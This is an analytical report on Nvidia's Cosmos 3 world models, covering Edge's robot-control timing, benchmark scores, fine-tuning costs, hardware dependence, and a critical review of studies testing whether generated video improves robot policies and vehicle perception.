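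Edge's "real-time" robot control needs a similar qualification. AWS's *Cosmos3-Edge, Cosmos3-Nano, and Cosmos3-Super models now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2026) describes Edge as generating 32 actions per inference at 15 Hz on Thor. The arm carries out 15 actions per second, but the model takes 1.53 seconds to compute each plan of 32. Nvidia's guide to adapting Edge says the arm moves continuously because the next plan is ready in time. The guide's sample code, however, computes a plan and carries out the first 16 actions before computing another. Those actions last 1.07 seconds, so the arm would stand still for well over half the time. To keep it moving, a developer has to compute the next plan while the arm is working and use at least 23 actions from each.

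Edge, the smaller reasoner, is less accurate overall, averaging 48.3 on Nvidia's robotics benchmarks compared with 55.1 for Nano and 57.8 for Super. It performs about as well as Qwen3-VL-8B, which scores 48.5 with four times as many parameters. Edge matches Super at counting objects (89.9 against 89.1), but falls far behind on visual logic (34.7 against 55.9) and on questions about causes in videos, where it scores less than half as much. A developer could reasonably use Edge to count pallets, but should send questions about causes to a larger model.

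Edge's generator is also more limited. It makes clips of 50 to 150 frames at up to 480p, without sound.

### Adapting a model to another robot or camera

To adapt Cosmos 3 to an arm it has never controlled, such as one with two cameras instead of the DROID robot's three, a team first records people steering the arm through its tasks. Nvidia's training code takes recordings in LeRobot v3, an open format that stores the camera video, joint positions, gripper state, actions and a written instruction. The guide recommends removing idle stretches and failed attempts. During training, the software randomly crops, rescales and recolours the images so that the policy doesn't depend on one exact view.

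The team then writes a configuration that defines how many numbers an action has, what they mean, how to scale them and how to arrange the camera pictures. A new camera layout needs no new layers, because the pictures still become ordinary picture tokens, but the generator needs training to learn what each part of the combined picture shows. A new action format needs new input and output layers, which the DROID recipe trains with five times the learning rate of the other weights. A team with one of the supported robots, such as a UR or WidowX arm, can avoid adding these layers by keeping Cosmos 3's original action format.

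The guide gives no minimum amount of data, but it does give the cost of Edge's DROID policy. Nvidia used 256 GB200 processors for about 68 hours, or 17,400 processor-hours, which is 67 times the estimate for generating 10,000 clips with Nano. (The text says that this run had 60,000 training steps, while the table of settings says 10,000.)

According to SiliconANGLE, Nvidia said at Edge's launch that developers can adapt the model in about a day. That is hard to reconcile with the DROID run, which would need about 725 processors to finish in a day. The claim is more plausible for a narrow job such as the ten LIBERO tasks, which Nano learned in about 1,500 steps.

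Nvidia's repository also has ready-made scripts for training on eight H100s. They can train the generators of Nano and Edge on captioned video, and their reasoners on examples such as ratings of physical plausibility. Another script trains Nano as a DROID policy. It is better suited to small experiments than to repeating Nvidia's result, which took 17,400 GB200-hours and would take eight H100s about three months even if an H100 were as fast as a GB200.

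For Super's generator, the script uses LoRA, a method that freezes the existing weights and trains small additions to them. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes for every weight it changes, because it also stores corrections and running averages. Super's generator has 32 billion weights, so training it this way would take 512 GB, and the frozen reasoner would take another 64 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB in total, which leaves little room for video. For a grid of 5,120 by 5,120 weights, or about 26 million, LoRA might add and train two narrow grids with a total of 164,000 weights. But such small additions may not be enough to teach the model something very different, such as thermal images.

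After training, two more scripts convert the model into formats that the usual serving programs can load. A team with a DROID-type arm can connect its policy directly to RoboLab and test it in simulation before running it on the real arm. Teams with other robots need their own simulated tasks.

### Dependence on Nvidia hardware

Cosmos 3 officially supports Linux and Nvidia's Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell processors. *Cosmos 3*, the model page for Nano, lists only the GB200 and H100 as test hardware. Some of the software requires Nvidia chips, including TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's fast serving program, and the NIM containers, which package a model with everything needed to run it. The containers support the four-bit format NVFP4 only on Blackwell.

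The weights are ordinary files of numbers, and Nvidia provides a version of the code in plain PyTorch. PyTorch, a programming library, and vLLM also run on other companies' processors. Under the open licence, another chipmaker could support Cosmos 3 without Nvidia's permission, but it would have to replace or test any routines written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Even Nvidia's own devices can need such work. On Jetson Thor, the instructions for running the Edge policy disable a step that normally speeds up the code, because the standard software package lacks routines for that chip.

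## Whether the synthetic data improves robots and vehicles

To find out whether synthetic video improves a robot or vehicle, a developer has to test the trained system on real cases. Generating 10,000 warehouse clips costs about $1,900 in computing, and that money is wasted if a forklift alarm trained on them misses as many workers as before. Video quality scores don't measure this, because a realistic clip can add nothing new to the alarm's training, while one with odd shadows can still help it recognize a crouching worker seen from above.

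*Cosmos 3* evaluates the model's own answers, images, video, sound, transfer and actions, but devotes no part of its results to training a separate detector or robot policy on generated video. Nvidia names synthetic data as the main near-term use and presents the image and image-to-video specialist models as better data generators, but its evidence for these two models consists of votes and benchmarks on their output. In November, Nvidia researchers wrote in *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* that showing a simulator meets downstream needs "still requires independent validation".

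### What a fair test needs

Suppose a company has 2,000 labelled clips from its own cameras. It trains one copy of a detector on the real clips alone, a second on the real clips plus clips from a simulator, and a third on the real clips plus generated ones. All three copies start from the same weights and train for the same number of steps. The company then scores them on real near misses from a building that appears in none of the training clips. Repeating each training run a few times would show how much the scores vary by chance.

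Equal training matters because adding data often means training for longer, which can raise a score by itself. *Cosmos-H-Surgical* (2025) fine-tuned a surgical robot's policy on 5, 10 or 20 real demonstrations, either alone or with 56 or 560 generated ones. Adding the generated data lowered the error in predicted movements on 40 held-out recordings. But the policies given generated data trained for 400 extra steps before the 200 steps that every policy had, so the longer training may explain part of the gain. The test also measured how closely the predicted movements matched recorded ones, not whether the robot could complete a task.

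The real test cases are the hardest part to get. If one alarm catches 80 per cent of near misses and another catches 85 per cent, the company needs roughly 460 real near misses for the difference to be twice its standard error. A company that is short of real near misses for training is also short of them for testing, so it may do best to keep most of them for the test and train on synthetic ones.

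### How generated data can help and harm

Generated clips can add rare events and unfamiliar lighting or buildings to training data. For robots, they can also show tasks that nobody has demonstrated, and an inverse dynamics model infers the actions from the video.

Expectations for the synthetic data are based on two projects from 2025. In DreamGen, a humanoid robot learned 22 new behaviours from generated videos, although the human demonstrations covered only a pick-and-place task in one setting. Nvidia's Cosmos-Drive-Dreams reported that generated driving video improved lane detection, object detection and driving policies, and helped with rare conditions.

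The same process can also make the trained system worse. Inherited labels may no longer match the picture, and the generator may add a person who has no label. A generated robot video may show a cup rising with only one finger touching it, and a policy that copies the movement will drop real cups. Generators also tend to repeat certain details. If one nearly always draws warehouse workers in yellow vests, the alarm may learn to detect the vest and miss a visitor in a dark coat. Training on another 10,000 clips from the same generator would reinforce that error.

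Most of the 2026 evidence comes from the older Predict 2.5 and Transfer 2.5 models. Cosmos 3 may do better, but that is an inference from its higher video scores.

### Seven tasks with a robot arm

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded-Dreamer*, come closest to the fair test. They taught a real Franka arm seven tasks, including pressing a button, sweeping up trash and slicing a sausage. For each task, they rebuilt the objects in a simulator from a few photographs and collected 100 to 150 simulated runs. They used those runs to fine-tune Predict 2.5 and an inverse dynamics model. Predict 2.5 then generated new videos from realistic starting images, and the inverse dynamics model inferred the actions in them.

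They trained two kinds of policy on the results, π0.5 and the simpler Diffusion Policy, and ran each task 20 times. The table shows their average success rates over the seven tasks.

| Training data for each task | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 4% | 9% |
| 5 real demonstrations | 9% | 14% |
| 50 generated demonstrations | 43% | 55% |
| 50 real demonstrations | 54% | 64% |
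| A few real and 50 generated demonstrations | 53% | 66% |

Fifty real demonstrations did at least as well as 50 generated ones on every task, with both policies. But a few real demonstrations plus 50 generated ones did about as well on average as 50 real ones. Jiang and colleagues' claim that this mixture matches or exceeds the real data is true of the averages for π0.5 but not of every task. On slicing, both policies did better with real data alone. If "a few" means five, the generated data saved people from recording about 45 real demonstrations per task.

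With new backgrounds and object arrangements, π0.5 succeeded in 49 per cent of attempts after training on generated data, compared with 16 per cent after training on real data. An image-editing model had varied the lighting, backgrounds and tablecloths in the generated data, and the real recordings were much less varied. The study doesn't include real recordings edited in the same way, so it shows that variety helps, but not that the robot's movements also had to be generated.

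On two drawer tasks, the gains also levelled off early. Success rose with the number of generated demonstrations until about 150, then barely changed. One likely reason is that further videos change how the scene looks but repeat much the same movements. A team planning to generate a million clips should first check for such a plateau.

Before fine-tuning the generator, Jiang and colleagues blanked out everything in the simulated frames except the arm and the objects it handled. When they skipped this step, the generated videos were distorted and π0.5's average success rate fell from 55 to 4 per cent.

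### A mobile robot in a real facility

*Physical AI for Intralogistics* (Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues, 2026) tested video transfer on a robot that carries goods through warehouses. The researchers work at Nvidia and at Idealworks, which makes the robot. They compared three policies, all of which came from Nvidia's navigation software and steered using a single camera.

The first policy trained only in Nvidia's simulated buildings. The second also trained on about 133,000 frames from a digital twin, a simulated copy of the Idealworks test centre. The third trained on those frames plus a realistic copy of each, made by Transfer 2.5. The researchers ran each policy about 30 times per scenario in the real building, alongside the company's production system, which uses a map and laser sensors.

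| Real scenario | Nvidia's buildings only | Digital twin | Digital twin and Cosmos | Production system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Narrow aisles | 83.3% | 96.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Parked robots and trolleys | 6.7% | 54.8% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Moving robots | 71.4% | 80.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Average | 65.3% | 82.9% | 91.7% | 100% |

Training in the digital twin produced two thirds of the rise from 65.3 to 91.7 per cent highlighted in the paper's summary. Cosmos added the other 8.8 points, nearly all of them in the scenario with parked obstacles. In the other three scenarios, the two site-trained policies differed by about one run at most. The Cosmos version was also faster, crossing the open floor in 27 seconds instead of 38.

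In a simulated copy of the obstacle course, the two policies succeeded about equally often, in 72 and 71 per cent of runs. The gain appeared only in the real building, as one would expect if the realistic frames had taught the policy to cope with real camera images. However, the Cosmos version had twice as many training frames, and the comparison did not include a version with the same number of extra frames made by varying the simulator's textures, or one trained on real footage from the building.

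The policy trained with Cosmos data was faster but less cautious. Among the parked obstacles, it averaged 0.24 collisions per run and triggered the safety scanner 4.4 times per run, while the policy without Cosmos data never collided and triggered the scanner 1.7 times per run. A warehouse might reasonably prefer the policy without Cosmos data, even though it gives up more often. The rules count any run with a collision as a failure, which would limit the Cosmos version's success rate to 76 per cent, so the published figures are not quite consistent.

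### Driving perception

In driving video, a generated pedestrian can look realistic but have a different pose from the simulated one. Azer and Flohr (2026) measured this in *BodyBridge* by using Transfer 2.5 to make pedestrians from the driving simulator CARLA look realistic, then comparing the generated bodies with the simulator's exact skeletons.

Azer and Flohr trace the problem to the control video. A depth map gives a pedestrian's outline, but the same outline can belong to someone facing the car or someone facing away. The generator can therefore turn a person around or swap the left and right legs while the street still looks right. Turning a person around can make a label for walking direction wrong, even though the label "pedestrian" is still correct. Azer and Flohr trained an extra control that marks each part of the body. For pedestrians within 15 metres, it raised the share of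 joints in the right place by 22 per cent. They also found that accurate poses are strongly associated with better pedestrian detection.

Two studies of other generators measured detection itself, using nuScenes, a public collection of street recordings filmed with six cameras. In *InstaDrive* (2026), a detector trained only on generated video achieved 93 per cent of the precision of one trained on real video. Adding generated video to the real set raised the detector's overall score from 48.3 to 51.9 out of 100. *InstaDrive* calls the generated set a "viable substitute" for real data, but the generator worked from the real set's labels, so people still had to film and annotate the streets first.

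Choosing what to generate may matter more than generating a lot. In *DriveDreamer-RSI*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) first found the 75 scenes in which a detector did worst. An AI agent then edited similar training scenes, for example by adding rain or types of object that were missing, and a video generator turned the edits into labelled clips. The detector trained on these clips reached a mean average precision of 46.0 out of 100. A version trained on about twice as many synthetic frames, which replayed scenes from the dataset, reached 41.9. The 75 scenes came from the validation set used for the final score. The researchers didn't train on them but did target the new data at them, so the gain on unseen streets could be smaller.

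### Filtering and its blind spots

Some generated clips will always be faulty, so a pipeline needs a judge to reject them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 clips are faulty, and an automatic judge rejects 80 per cent of the faulty clips and 10 per cent of the good ones. That leaves 720 good clips and 40 faulty ones, so about 5 per cent of the training set is still faulty, and generating more clips doesn't lower that percentage. If the judge mainly misses errors in brief contacts, most of those 40 clips will show false contacts, and the trained system will consistently learn that error.

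Grounded-Dreamer replays the recovered actions in the simulator and keeps only those that complete the task, which is a better test for robot tasks than having a model watch the video. In one example, the generated video shows a successful grasp, but the attempt fails in the replay because the gripper is in the wrong place. π0.5's average success rate fell from 55 to 42 per cent when runs that had failed the replay made up a fifth of the training data, and to 24 per cent when they made up half.

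The replay also has limits. It tests only the actions, so a video in which the cup changes colour halfway through will still pass. The results depend on how accurately the objects are rebuilt in simulation. If the simulated cup is less slippery than the real one, some grasps that work in the replay will fail in the kitchen. The replay also can't reliably check tasks with objects that simulators model badly, such as a wet cloth.

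*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (2026), a study of unusual situations on the road, used Cosmos 3 Nano to generate clips of normal and dangerous reactions to the same kind of scene. Most clips were five seconds long, and people reviewed them in two rounds. Nano also estimated the car's speed and heading from the videos. Because the same model had generated those videos, the researchers also required agreement from a separate measurement of movement in the picture and from a human reviewer. Only 68 clips entered the release this way. At one minute per clip in each round, reviewing 10,000 clips twice would take 333 hours, more than the 258 processor-hours Nano needs to generate them.

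### From months to days

At launch, Nvidia said Cosmos 3 would cut development cycles from months to days. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Ships the Foundation Model Physical AI Has Been Waiting For* (2026) went further, saying that generated environments "replace costly real-world data collection".

Nvidia's later measurements cover how quickly and cheaply data can be made. In November, Nvidia (2026) introduced Cosmos Data Factory, a set of workflows that a coding agent can run from two prompts. Nvidia reported that it assembles datasets up to 60 times faster and makes driving scenarios 45 times more cheaply than traditional methods. 商傳媒's *輝達推 Cosmos 數據工廠 實體 AI 訓練成本大砍逾四成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the output and price behind the driving claim as about 130 labelled clips a day at about $2.66 each. Nvidia measured daily output on a server with eight processors, so the price equals $1.80 per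 processor-hour, which leaves little money for human inspection.

At that rate, 10,000 driving clips would take one server 77 days, or 11 servers a week. But if a project spends 60 of its 100 days collecting data and that part becomes 60 times faster, the project still takes 41 days, because training, trials on real machines and safety approval take as long as before. Abi Hana and colleagues, for instance, still list tests at more sites and industrial safety requirements as work to do before production.

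Adopters' results are hard to interpret. 商傳媒 reports that companies using Cosmos for visual inspection of products cut manual engineering work by 85 per cent and improved recall, the share of real defects found, by 24 per cent. It gives no starting value and doesn't say whether the increase is relative or in percentage points, so recall that began at 50 per cent could have risen to either 62 or 74. In a case study, Nvidia (2026) reports that the electronics maker Wistron improved defect detection by 5 to 20 per cent. Wistron used Omniverse and another Nvidia simulation tool together with Cosmos, so the gain can't be attributed to generated data alone. Nvidia's announcements list most of the other companies only as users, without results. Idealworks is more informative because it published its trials, including the ones its learned policies failed.

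### Real data or simulation alone

The argument for real data is that it contains the right physics, the right cameras and the customer's own building. In Jiang and colleagues' results, 50 real demonstrations beat 50 generated ones on average under familiar conditions. But real demonstrations from one table taught the robot little about other tables, and filming at dozens of tables would take much longer than changing an image. Collecting more real examples of crashes and near misses may also be unacceptable.

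Conventional simulation is a stronger alternative because it also offers variety and rare events, with exact labels. *WorkIng* (2026) tested it on highway work zones. A detector trained only on CARLA images scored 5.65 out of 100 for average precision on real photographs, too low to be useful in practice. Adding the same simulated images to real ones improved two detectors by 13.5 and 17.6 per cent relative to training on real images alone. A video generator would have to beat that improvement to justify its extra cost and label errors, but most studies compare generated data only with real data.

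Robot policies can learn from simulation without real demonstrations. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) trained an earlier Cosmos-based policy on about 800 simulated demonstrations for each of four tasks. On a real arm, the policy succeeded in 14 of 40 attempts (35 per cent). It did better than Diffusion Policy trained on 10 or 50 real demonstrations, but the Cosmos policy is much larger, which gives it an advantage in the comparison. It had also been trained on ordinary video beforehand, which may have made the simulator's artificial look less of a problem.

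Defenders of generation reply that simulators and simple image changes miss much of how real places vary. In *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), its paper on Transfer 2.5, Nvidia argues that brightening or recolouring a picture can't produce the structured changes a robot meets in a new room. The best evidence for this view is the Idealworks obstacle course, where the two policies performed equally in simulation but differed by 28.5 points in the building. Idealworks could test the argument properly by training two more versions, one with extra simulated frames in varied textures and one with a day of real footage, and running both on the same course.
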